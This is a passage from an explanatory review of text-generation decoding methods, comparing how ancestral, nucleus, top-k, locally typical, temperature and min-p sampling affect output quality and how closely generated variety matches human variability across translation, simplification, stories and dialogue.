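Flan-T5 and GPT-2 had extra training on the simplification and story data. The dialogue model is the medium-sized DialoGPT in the paper's text but the large one in its tables. A co-author's lecture slides, *Large language models & human language processing* (Fernández, 2024), also list the large one and add that it had extra training on everyday conversations.

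For each prompt, Giulianelli and colleagues drew ten outputs of at most 100 tokens and compared them with up to ten human texts, or five for dialogue. They ran different decoder settings on different tasks:

| Decoder | Translation | Simplification | Stories | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nucleus, *p* | 0.85, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 |
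| Top-k, *k* | 30, 40 | – | – | 30, 40 |
| Locally typical, τ | – | 0.2, 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.95 |
| Temperature | 0.5, 0.75 | – | 0.5 | – |

Only ancestral sampling and nucleus sampling at 0.9 appear in all four columns. Most of the other settings are mild. The exceptions are temperature 0.5 and locally typical sampling at 0.2, which stops adding tokens once the selected tokens hold 20% of the probability.

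In the results below, lexical distance compares single words, syntactic distance compares pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, and semantic distance compares embeddings.

### How much people varied

People's texts varied most in dialogue on all three distance measures. Many pairs of replies shared no words, though some of these still had similar meanings. Translations and simplifications varied least, since both tasks require writers to keep the original content. Simplifications varied more in syntax than translations did, probably because the instructions asked writers to try different kinds of rewriting.

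Stories for the same prompt varied a lot in words and content but little in syntax. Length may partly explain this, because a story of several hundred words contains most of the common pairs of parts of speech. Two long stories will therefore look alike on this measure of syntax even if their sentences are built differently.

The human control gives the average Wasserstein distance between two groups of people:

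| Human control | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Simplification | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Stories | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

The two groups matched each other best on meaning in translation and simplification, and best on words and syntax in stories.

The control values are probably somewhat too high, because smaller samples differ more by chance. Splitting ten human texts leaves five per group, which gives ten pairwise distances, whereas ten generated texts give 45. A generator can therefore look closer to the human level than it would with larger human groups.

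### Too little variety in translation, too much in dialogue

Giulianelli and colleagues used ancestral sampling to study the models themselves. The table gives the average signed differences for self-variability, which are negative where the outputs were too similar to one another.

| Ancestral sampling | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.249 | −0.152 | −0.129 |
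| Simplification | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.017 |
| Stories | −0.001 | +0.069 | +0.004 |
| Dialogue | +0.060 | +0.041 | +0.065 |

Compared with human writing, OpusMT's translations varied far too little, Flan-T5's simplifications slightly too little, and DialoGPT's replies too much. Giulianelli and colleagues also describe GPT-2's stories as too varied, but on average that is true only of their syntax. The stories varied in words and meaning about as much as people's did.

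The match on individual prompts can be poor even when the average is near zero. The average Wasserstein distance for the meaning of GPT-2's stories was 0.096, nearly twice the human control. In the cross-variability results, GPT-2's stories were further from human stories than human stories were from each other on all three distances, which gives more support to the claim of excess variety in stories.

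#### Individual prompts

One sentence in the translation data reads "Several companies have thus far reacted cautiously when it comes to hiring". Ten translators used six German phrases for "reacted cautiously", including "zurückhaltend reagiert" (reacted with restraint) and "mit Vorsicht reagiert" (reacted with caution). All ten OpusMT outputs contained "vorsichtig reagiert", the most literal option.

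Some of the human variability in this example comes from loose translation. Fernández shows five of the human versions, which translate "several companies" in four different ways. One has "viele Firmen" ("many companies"), and another has companies reacting with "Vorsichtsmaßnahmen" (precautionary measures). A generator that matched the translators' variability might have to translate just as loosely.

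The hiring sentence comes from a group of severe mismatches that Giulianelli and colleagues selected for closer reading. In all of the worst translation cases, the outputs were too similar to each other, and in most they were identical or nearly identical. OpusMT matched human variability well on other sentences, such as one about a man who had only recently begun to feel sorry for the grief he caused.

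In one conversation, the last speaker has a business call to take. All five human replies are short and agreeable, such as "Sure! Go ahead." DialoGPT mostly produced longer statements, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". In most of the dialogue mismatches that Giulianelli and colleagues read, the generated replies were similarly fluent but did too many different things and often did not suit the conversation. A few mismatches came from very short, generic replies such as "haha".

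A model's outputs can also vary more than people's because the model lacks information that people had, which no decoder can supply. One story prompt was for a history-book entry about an event in a fictional world, with the instruction that all the top-level comments in the Reddit thread take place in the same world and should fit together. People could read the other comments and build on them, so their stories were quite similar. GPT-2, using locally typical sampling, had only the prompt, and its stories differed much more from one another.

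#### Conflicting results from earlier translation models

The finding on translation conflicts with earlier work that used the same human translations. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, collected these translations from ten translators and compared them with samples from their English–German model. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two texts share. Two human translations of the same sentence had an expected BLEU of 32.1, and two samples from the model had 24.2, so the model's samples varied more. The gap was larger for English–French, with 44.5 for people and 28.6 for the model.

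Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, also found that samples varied widely. They used ancestral sampling to draw 1,000 translations from an English–German model for each sentence in a news test set. For 46.7% of the sentences, all 1,000 translations were different.

OpusMT's nearly identical outputs are therefore unusual for a translation model. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that it was trained with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give every incorrect token a little probability, and they cite Eikema and Aziz on how this damages samples. But spreading probability out should make samples more varied, so label smoothing does not explain why OpusMT's were so similar. The published figures do not show whether the cause lies in the model or in how the outputs were drawn. Without OpusMT, the claim that generators vary too little on constrained tasks depends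 on the much smaller shortfall in variability on simplification.

### The comparison of decoders

In their main comparison, Giulianelli and colleagues averaged the Wasserstein distance for cross-variability over all prompts for each decoder setting. Most settings gave averages close to those for ancestral sampling, which were always below 0.1. They describe this as "in the same ballpark" as the human control.

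The gap between ancestral sampling and the human control depended on the task. Ancestral sampling was about 1.1 times the control in simplification, 1.6 times in translation, and between 1.6 and 2.7 times in stories. Only three of the study's 72 averages (24 combinations of task and setting, with three distances each) exceed 0.1, all of them at temperature 0.5.

The next table gives the lowest and highest average for each task. It leaves out the translation results at temperature 0.5 because they are hard to interpret.

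| Task | Distance | Cross-variability | Self-variability | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lexical | 0.067–0.070 | 0.250–0.282 | 0.043 |
| | Syntactic | 0.056–0.058 | 0.155–0.181 | 0.035 |
| | Semantic | 0.043–0.045 | 0.130–0.148 | 0.028 |
| Simplification | Lexical | 0.048–0.069 | 0.075–0.217 | 0.043 |
| | Syntactic | 0.056–0.078 | 0.090–0.245 | 0.050 |
| | Semantic | 0.028–0.036 | 0.045–0.097 | 0.026 |
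| Stories | Lexical | 0.050–0.087 | 0.075–0.159 | 0.026 |
| | Syntactic | 0.079–0.181 | 0.097–0.190 | 0.031 |
| | Semantic | 0.078–0.087 | 0.096–0.142 | 0.051 |
| Dialogue | Lexical | 0.079–0.091 | 0.092–0.100 | – |
| | Syntactic | 0.084–0.088 | 0.106–0.116 | – |
| | Semantic | 0.094–0.097 | 0.110–0.113 | – |

On translation, OpusMT looks acceptable on cross-variability but very poor on self-variability, where even the best lexical result in the table is nearly six times the human control. The decoding algorithms give similar results, perhaps because OpusMT's outputs are already so similar under ancestral sampling that truncation has little variety left to remove.

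#### Simplification

The decoder had its clearest effect on self-variability in simplification. These are the lexical results in full, with the Wasserstein distances first and then the signed differences in means:

| Setting | Cross, Wasserstein | Self, Wasserstein | Cross, signed | Self, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.048 | 0.075 | −0.019 | −0.042 |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.099 | −0.039 | −0.086 |
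| Locally typical 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.098 | −0.038 | −0.085 |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.115 | −0.048 | −0.107 |
| Locally typical 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.217 | −0.048 | −0.214 |
| Human control | 0.043 | 0.043 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Switching from ancestral sampling to locally typical sampling at 0.2 raises the cross-variability distance by 0.021 and the self-variability distance by 0.142, nearly seven times as much. The signed differences show that cross-variability may not reflect a loss of variety among the outputs. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 and locally typical sampling at 0.2 have the same cross-variability result, −0.048, but the shortfall in variety is twice as large with locally typical sampling. This can happen because near-copies of one simplification can still be a normal distance from each human version.

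Nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability at each step, but it about doubled the shortfall in lexical variety, from 0.042 to 0.086.

#### Truncation reduced variety every time

Across the four tasks, Giulianelli and colleagues ran 17 truncation settings and measured three distances for each. The signed results for self-variability, unlike the main figure, show that in all 51 cases the outputs were more similar to one another, on average, than under ancestral sampling. They also show that stricter settings always removed more variety. Outputs varied less with nucleus sampling at 0.9 than at 0.95, less with a *k* of 30 than of 40, and less with locally typical sampling at 0.2 than at 0.95.

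Many of these reductions are tiny. In translation, top-k sampling with *k* = 40 changed the average lexical distance by only 0.001. The size of the effect varies a great deal between tasks, as the signed lexical differences show:

| Task | Ancestral | Nucleus 0.9 | Locally typical 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.249 | −0.262 | – |
| Simplification | −0.042 | −0.107 | −0.214 |
| Stories | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.042 |
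| Dialogue | +0.060 | +0.040 | +0.028 |

The loss of variety moves translation and simplification further from the human level, because their outputs are already too similar. In dialogue, where replies vary too much, it brings the average closer to the human level.

Dialogue also shows that decoders can change the amount of variability without improving the match to people. The dialogue decoders produced clearly different amounts of variety, but their average Wasserstein distances were almost the same. For example, locally typical sampling at 0.2 cut the average excess in semantic variability from 0.065 to 0.016, but the average Wasserstein distance stayed at 0.113. The distance rises as much for too little variety on a prompt as for too much, so gains on some conversations can cancel out losses on others. The decoder probably made replies more alike even in conversations where they already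 varied too little.

### Unusual results at temperature 0.5

The largest gap in the main comparison is in GPT-2's stories, where the syntactic cross-variability distance was 0.181 at temperature 0.5, compared with 0.082 for ancestral sampling and 0.031 for the human control. The lexical distance also rose, from 0.053 with ancestral sampling to 0.087 at temperature 0.5, while the semantic distance rose only from 0.079 to 0.087.

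Lowering the temperature made the stories more alike in words and meaning, as expected, but it roughly doubled their excess in syntactic variability, from 0.069 to 0.137. The paper does not explain this increase. Repetition is a possible cause, since models at low temperatures tend to get stuck repeating a phrase. Two stories stuck on different phrases would each contain a few pairs of parts of speech many times over but have few of those pairs in common, so they would differ greatly in syntax even though each is monotonous.

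The translation results at temperature 0.5 are harder to explain:

| Translation, signed difference | Ancestral | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-variability, lexical | −0.249 | −0.282 | −0.180 |
| Self-variability, semantic | −0.129 | −0.148 | −0.035 |
| Cross-variability, lexical | −0.031 | −0.029 | +0.061 |
| Cross-variability, semantic | −0.014 | −0.013 | +0.077 |

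Lowering the temperature to 0.75 made the translations more alike, as expected. Lowering it further to 0.5 apparently made them more varied than ancestral sampling did. It also moved them away from the human translations, much more than any other translation setting did.

Temperature 0.5 sharpens every next-token distribution more than 0.75 does, so the formula doesn't explain this reversal. A mislabelled run or a batch of faulty outputs would produce such a result. The semantic figures are consistent with faulty outputs on some sentences. The average shortfall in variety was only 0.035, but the Wasserstein distance was 0.142, about as large as for the other settings, so the outputs still matched people poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues do not comment on these results, which are weak evidence about temperature in either direction.

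### Does ancestral sampling match people best?

Giulianelli and colleagues report that ancestral sampling matches human variability best on every task except dialogue. Their cross-variability averages support this only for simplification, where ancestral sampling has the lowest Wasserstein distance on all three measures.

| Task | Distance | Ancestral sampling | Lowest average | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
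| Translation | Lexical | 0.0676 | 0.0669 | Top-k 40 |
| | Syntactic | 0.0556 | 0.0555 | Top-k 40 |
| | Semantic | 0.0431 | 0.0428 | Top-k 40 |
| Stories | Lexical | 0.0528 | 0.0504 | Locally typical 0.2 |
| | Syntactic | 0.0825 | 0.0785 | Locally typical 0.2 |
| | Semantic | 0.0788 | 0.0777 | Nucleus 0.9 |

These gaps range from 0.0001 to 0.004. The tables give no margins of error, and another draw of ten outputs per prompt could easily change the order, so "about as good as any other setting" is a more accurate description than "best".

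The self-variability results support the claim more strongly. Outside dialogue, ancestral sampling has the lowest distance in seven of nine comparisons. The two exceptions are the doubtful translation run at temperature 0.5 and the syntax of stories, where GPT-2 varied too much and locally typical sampling at 0.2 reduced the excess.

In dialogue, ancestral sampling never comes first on either measure. Its cross-variability distance for meaning is the highest of the seven settings, but the range is again small, from 0.094 to 0.097.

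### Limits of the comparison

Giulianelli and colleagues tested a narrow range of settings. They used no temperature above 1, so their results can't show whether a higher temperature would have restored some of the variety missing from translation and simplification. They ran no temperature experiments for simplification or dialogue, although dialogue is the task where a lower temperature might have helped most. They also tested no nucleus sampling threshold below 0.85 and no top-k value below 30. They acknowledge the narrow range by limiting their conclusion to configurations "typically considered as appropriate".

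They also left out decoders that search for probable texts, which can reduce variety much more. Ott and colleagues compared 200 English–French translations from beam search with 200 from ancestral sampling. They matched each output to the most similar of ten human translations and counted how many of the ten received a match. On average, the samples matched 7.4 human translations and the beam search outputs matched 5.0. The more usual beam of five candidates matched only 1.9, partly because it produced fewer outputs.

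The 100-token limit mainly affects the stories, because human texts for the other tasks have at most 91 tokens. The shortest human story has 104, so every generated story was shorter than every human one. The paper does not report whether the human stories were shortened before the comparison. If they were, the results describe only the openings of stories; otherwise, the difference in length alone would create large distances. A 100-word output and a story of the median length, 540 words, can match on at most 200 of their 640 words, so their lexical distance would be at least 0.69 under any decoder. That would leave less room for decoders to differ on cross-variability.

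The study also uses only one model per task, so it cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model. The conflict with earlier translation studies shows that this matters. The small number of human texts adds noise, especially in dialogue, where five replies give ten pairwise distances, and for story prompts with only five stories.

### The claim that the results support

Mild decoder settings have similar effects on cross-variability. Nucleus sampling from 0.85 to 0.95, top-k with 30 or 40 tokens and locally typical sampling at 0.95 all stay within about 0.012 of ancestral sampling on every task. This similarity does not extend to the variety of a generator's own outputs. On that measure, nucleus sampling at 0.9 adds 0.040 to the lexical distance from people in simplification, which is almost as much as the distance between two human groups. Locally typical sampling at 0.2 adds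 0.142.

In translation, simplification and dialogue, the choice of decoder changed the size of the mismatch in self-variability but not its direction. OpusMT (translation) and Flan-T5 (simplification) varied too little under every decoder, and DialoGPT (dialogue) varied too much. Truncation consistently reduced variety, even in the models that already had too little.

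## How does this differ from judging whether a single output is good?

A reader can judge the quality of a single output by reading it. Judging calibration to human variability involves all the texts the system could have produced, and checks whether they occur about as often as they would among people, so a generator can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

Suppose 100 people answer "What is the capital of Australia?" from memory. Seventy say Canberra, 25 say Sydney and 5 say Melbourne. A generator that always answers "Canberra" is right every time, but it leaves out the answers of 30 people. A generator that gives the three answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 matches the distribution of people's answers exactly, but it is wrong 30% of the time.

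A quality score on its own never gives a reason for variety. Zhang and colleagues define a generator's quality as the average human rating of its texts. If *r*(*x*) is the rating of text *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the generator writes it, the average is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)$$

If we average the ratings of individual outputs, no generator can score higher than one that writes the top-rated text every time. A single output also doesn't show how much a generator's outputs vary. Giulianelli and colleagues object that researchers usually collect only one human text for each prompt and evaluate only one output.

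### Replies to a marriage proposal

One conversation in the dialogue data ends with a marriage proposal. Giulianelli and colleagues present it as an example of a good match on cross-variability, because DialoGPT's replies differed from the human replies about as much as the human replies differed from each other. Several of DialoGPT's replies would still be poor answers. One begins with thanks and continues, "It's not a question of the strength or weakness of the plot". Another is "If you want to have a hug?", which is neither a yes nor a no. A third begins "I don't need your love".

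This failure differs from the Canberra example, where the generator is wrong because it reproduces people's mistakes, because few people would answer a proposal by discussing a plot. Comparing exact frequencies would reveal how rare that answer is among people, but comparing distances can miss it.

Giulianelli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest replacing the distances with measures of specific properties, such as toxicity or readability. Researchers could then check whether a generator produces unreadable replies as rarely as people do. This would include quality in the comparison without assuming that every output should be the best one.

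### How decoders came to be chosen for quality

A translation system normally has to return one translation, and the most probable one seemed the obvious choice. Finding it is impractical because there are too many possible sentences, so developers used beam search to find a highly probable one instead. The source sentence limits what a translation can say, which kept the results from becoming too generic or repetitive.

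The same approach failed on open-ended text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidates got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more, it stopped immediately. Ancestral sampling avoided the loop but drifted into nonsense about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

Holtzman and colleagues called such bland, incoherent or repetitive text "degeneration". They also found that each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, so a search for probable text tends to end in a loop. They proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy for both bland repetition and incoherence, because it draws at random but excludes the unreliable tail.

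Holtzman and colleagues argued for nucleus sampling partly by comparing the perplexity of generated text with that of human text. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoder. Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 8 means that the tokens were as surprising, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely ones. They argued that a good decoder should come close to the human value instead of going as low as possible. Nucleus sampling came closest, while beam search and top-k sampling produced text that was too probable and ancestral sampling produced text that was not probable enough.

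This comparison with human writing covers a whole collection of passages at once. A generator's passages from thousands of different openings might resemble human writing overall even if it wrote nearly the same passage every time it received a given opening. Giulianelli and colleagues compare generated and human text prompt by prompt, which would reveal this lack of variation.

#### The most probable translation

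Translation researchers had meanwhile found that beam search produced translations that were too short, and that considering more candidates often made them worse. The most probable translation was often an empty one. Many researchers blamed the models or the way they were trained, but Eikema and Aziz, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed much of the problem on searching for the most probable output.

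An empty translation can be more probable than any full one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text immediately, and its most probable full translation has 25 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. That full translation has a probability of 0.7^25, or about 0.00013, so the empty one is more than seven times as probable. Ancestral sampling would still produce the empty translation only once in a thousand attempts on average, since the rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of full translations.

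Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. For held-out sentences, they compared human translations, ancestral samples and beam search outputs by length, word choice and word order. The samples resembled the human translations fairly well on all three, while the beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short. A thousand samples per sentence covered, on average, between 16.4% and 57.8% of the model's probability, depending on the language pair and direction. Because so much of the probability lay outside the samples, they concluded that the single most probable translation was "essentially arbitrary".

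"Is MAP Decoding All You Need?" recommends minimum Bayes risk decoding rather than giving users a random sample. Ancestral sampling shows what a model has learned, but a system that must return one translation still needs a rule for choosing it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws many samples to represent the model's uncertainty, then returns a translation that is, on average, most similar to the others. A decoder such as nucleus sampling represents uncertainty and chooses the output in the same step, so a threshold that improves the typical output also changes the uncertainty that the outputs appear to express.

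*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also argues that researchers should judge a model as a whole distribution, but for different reasons. It examines why the most probable outputs are bad and whether searching for them can still be useful.

### Plotting quality against diversity

Comparing decoders on quality alone can favour whichever one has the least random setting. Two studies in 2020 therefore varied each decoder's settings and plotted output quality against diversity.

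| | Nadeem and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, further trained on news | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
| Prompts | First 10 tokens of a text | First 20 words of a text |
| Length of outputs | 40 to 50 tokens | 30 tokens |
| Human raters | 602 | 146, chosen by a qualifying test |
| Main measures of diversity | Overlap between outputs; entropy of their word sequences | Estimated entropy of the outputs |

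Nadeem and colleagues asked raters how likely each text was to appear in a news article, on a scale from 0 to 5. Twenty-five people rated each text, and its score was the average rating from the 20 who took longest. Top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling produced text of similar quality when set to give the same diversity. Combining two methods did not improve quality. Top-k sampling with *k* = 500 and a temperature of 0.8 scored about the same as top-k alone with *k* = 30.

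Zhang and colleagues tested 20 settings on 48 prompts, with ten texts for each combination. Raters graded five texts at a time, all for the same prompt but each from a different setting. The researchers then compared the grades in pairs, which gave over 38,000 comparisons. A text scored 1 for the better grade, −1 for the worse grade, and 0 for a tie. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between settings mean little.

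Ancestral sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest quality. The decoders' quality was similar over a wide range of entropy. But at low entropy, where decoders change the model's probabilities most, nucleus sampling did better than top-k, and top-k did better than temperature sampling.

The same study found that quality ratings for 100 continuations generally rose with the probability the model gave the text, up to a point, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the "likelihood trap". In one of their examples, a continuation with a log probability of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of ancestral samples were past the turning point, so the trap mainly affects methods that search for probable text.

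### Why equal trade-off curves do not mean an equal match to people

Each point on a trade-off curve represents a sampling setting with its own amount of diversity. If the curves for top-k and nucleus sampling coincide, a developer can get the same compromises from either method. But temperatures of 0.5 and 1 can lie on the same curve and still produce very different amounts of diversity. People's responses to a given prompt vary by a particular amount, so at most a small part of the curve can match that amount.

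Even at the right level of diversity, the texts can be the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim of text generation as maximising the average rating plus λ times the entropy, where λ is the importance of diversity for the task:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x) + \lambda H(Q)$$

This has the same form as the objective that temperature sampling maximises, with ratings in place of logits and λ in place of the temperature. The solution is therefore a softmax too:

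$$Q(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{\sum_u e^{r(u)/\lambda}}$$

The formula contains no term for how often people write each text. Suppose raters give the same grade to "Sure! Go ahead." and "By all means, attend to your call". The ideal generator would use them equally often, even if people wrote the first fifty times as often as the second. Zhang and colleagues chose this kind of objective because, they argue, people make errors that a perfect model should not imitate, and a standard based on ratings allows a model to write better than people.

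A curve also averages over prompts, so outputs with the right average diversity can still vary too much on some prompts and too little on others. This may have happened in the dialogue results of Giulianelli and colleagues.

Diversity can also come from the prompts. Nadeem and colleagues measured diversity automatically by generating 10,000 completions of news openings and calculating how much the completions overlapped. Openings about football and elections lead to different texts, even if the generator completes each opening the same way every time. The measure is useful for comparing decoders on the same openings, but it does not isolate how much responses to a single prompt vary.

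The trade-off studies do not confirm the finding of Giulianelli and colleagues that common decoders have similar effects. Nadeem and colleagues compared the quality of decoders' outputs at equal diversity, whereas Giulianelli and colleagues used common settings and compared the outputs' spread with people's. Two decoders could match in quality at equal diversity but differ in spread at their usual settings, because those settings remove different amounts of variety.

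### The dispute over min-p

The argument over min-p sampling is a more recent case in which both sides discussed quality and diversity, but neither compared the outputs' variety with people's. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both, especially at high temperatures. Their main benchmark results were for Mistral 7B, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

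| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, nucleus | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K, nucleus | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Min-p's large advantages over nucleus sampling come at temperatures of 1.5 and above, where nucleus sampling fails. Both methods did best at 0.7, where they were nearly equal. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. At a temperature of 3, the model did about as well as guessing with min-p, and usually gave no usable answer with nucleus sampling.

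Fifty-four people graded sets of three short stories generated by Llama 3 70B on a scale from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, with the looser of the two thresholds tested for each method, min-p scored 8.02 for quality and 7.74 for diversity, against 7.67 and 7.04 for nucleus sampling. Sampling without truncation scored 7.96 and 7.66, almost the same as min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper had left out these scores for untruncated sampling, a third of all the ratings collected. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the table.

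After correction, Schaeffer and colleagues found only one significant comparison, which was for quality between min-p and untruncated sampling at a temperature of 3. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in response, and min-p was again ahead only in conditions where it scored worse than it did at lower temperatures. A user who wanted the best stories would have had no reason to choose those conditions.

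Schaeffer and colleagues also ran the mathematics test on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures and with six thresholds for each truncation method. They compared each method's best score after the same amount of tuning. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with the standard format, and min-p then scored higher on 2 of 12 models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that all the samplers perform about equally when tuned equally, but say that confirming this would take more research.

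The diversity ratings are weak evidence about variability. Everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so the scores depend heavily on which three the model wrote. Raters also gave higher scores to stories that seemed more creative or distinct. Because no human stories were included for comparison, a rise from 7 to 8 does not show whether the stories moved closer to the variety of human writing or past it.

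### Accuracy at ordinary temperatures

The tests of min-p left open whether truncation helps at the temperatures people normally use. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and ran ten of them with several truncation methods. The tasks were 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. Including extra checks, La Rosa graded 232,700 outputs.

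When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, many more outputs ran to the length limit or contained no answer, but the share of confidently wrong answers did not rise. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of the outputs. In that sample, the Llama-3.1 outputs that reached the limit were all coherent but unfinished at 0.7 and all degenerate text at 1.3.

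Truncation helped where temperature had lowered accuracy. In the four fragile models tested with truncation, every truncation method raised accuracy at a temperature of 1.3, and the best method for each model and task brought it to within six points of its level at 0.7. In six models that kept their accuracy, the largest gain in 96 comparisons at 0.7 or 1.0 was 3.3 points. With only 50 questions per task, a true gain of up to 9 points remains possible.

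These results largely reconcile the two sides of the min-p dispute. Min-p limits the loss of accuracy at high temperatures, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Researchers who choose the best temperature for each method, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, can avoid the temperatures where that loss occurs.

La Rosa measured only accuracy, so the study cannot show how truncation affected variety. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 26, ten identical solutions that reach 26 score the same as ten different ones that do. Truncation could therefore narrow the range of solutions without changing accuracy. The models were also small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters), and nearly all the tests ran without extended reasoning.

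### When any of several attempts may succeed

Variety has a practical value when a system can try a problem several times and check the results, for example by running tests on computer code. Researchers measure this with pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, then

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - (1 - P)^K$$

A sampling setting that makes the typical output worse can make the best of 20 outputs much better. Suppose a test has two questions. At a low temperature, a model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. At a higher temperature, it solves them 60% and 10% of the time. With one attempt per question, the model solves an average of 45% of the questions at the low temperature and 35% at the higher one. With 20 attempts per question, the average share solved at least once is 50% at the low temperature, because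 the second question remains unsolved, and 94% at the higher one.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied this with four models on tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. On nearly all the questions, the model either succeeded every time at a temperature near zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or failed near zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined.

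The best temperature varies by question, so dividing the attempts among several temperatures may work better than using one. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible division. For at least some values of *K*, it beat any single temperature used for every *K* by about 10%. Choosing a single temperature to suit each *K* achieved most of that gain.

One reason is that dividing the attempts leaves fewer for each temperature. Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures, and each question has a 5% chance of being solved per attempt at its own best temperature but no chance at the other's. Splitting 20 attempts evenly between the two temperatures gives each question ten useful attempts and a 40% chance of being solved. A compromise temperature with a 3% chance per attempt on both questions makes all 20 attempts useful and raises the chance to 46%. If the compromise gave only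 2% per attempt, the chance would be 33%, and splitting would be better. Orly and colleagues show that, for hard questions like these, splitting is better only when the compromise temperature is less than half as effective as the best one.

The other reason is that only some questions affect the choice of temperature. With 100 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve the easy questions at any sensible temperature and will almost never solve the extremely hard ones. The choice depends on the questions that take roughly 100 attempts to solve, and their useful temperature ranges overlap considerably.

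Variety raises pass@K only if it leads to a correct answer, and failed attempts carry no penalty. The temperature that maximizes pass@K also changes with K, the number of attempts. The variability of people's responses to a prompt does not depend on how many attempts a system gets, so a temperature tuned for pass@K would reproduce that variability only by coincidence.

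## Why do different decoding algorithms have similar effects?

The common decoding algorithms all start from the same next-token probabilities. Most of them can only sharpen or flatten those probabilities and cut off the least likely tokens, so they differ more in how much variety they remove than in which tokens they favour. This helps explain why Giulianelli and colleagues found most common settings about equally far from human texts. It also means no setting can correct a model that ranks an implausible token above a plausible one.

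### One ranking for every decoder

*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that at each step, the decoder applies a rule that turns the model's scores into probabilities. Those scores are the decoder's only information about whether a token makes sense.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling keep a block from the top of it. Any combination of these four methods therefore has the same form at each step:

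$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in \text{top } n} p(u)^{1/T}} \text{ for the } n \text{ most probable tokens}, \qquad q(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The methods can differ only in the temperature *T* and the number of tokens kept, *n*. Temperature sampling alone keeps the whole vocabulary. When two methods use the same *T* and *n*, they sample from the same distribution.

Suppose that in the five-token example, token C is nonsense and D is sensible. A decoder of this kind can't keep D without also keeping C, and C will always be at least as likely as D. C is 1.5 times as likely as D under ancestral sampling and 1.2 times as likely at temperature 2, and higher temperatures bring the ratio closer to 1.

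Common settings also change the next-token distribution little at any one step. When a decoder truncates without changing the temperature, the total variation distance (TVD) between the old and new distributions equals the probability it discarded. Two nucleus thresholds between 0.9 and 1 therefore produce distributions that differ by at most 0.1 in TVD at a single step. The changes can add up over a text, however. A threshold of 0.95 discards up to 5% of the probability at each step, so over 20 tokens it could rule out up to 64% of the texts that ancestral sampling would produce.

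#### Which shared properties matter for quality

Nadeem and colleagues proved that top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling (with temperatures below 1) share three properties at each step. They lower the entropy, keep the tokens in the same order of probability, and preserve the "slope", meaning the gaps between the surviving tokens' log probabilities stay in the same proportions. Nadeem and colleagues then designed decoders that broke these properties and compared them with the standard methods on quality and diversity.

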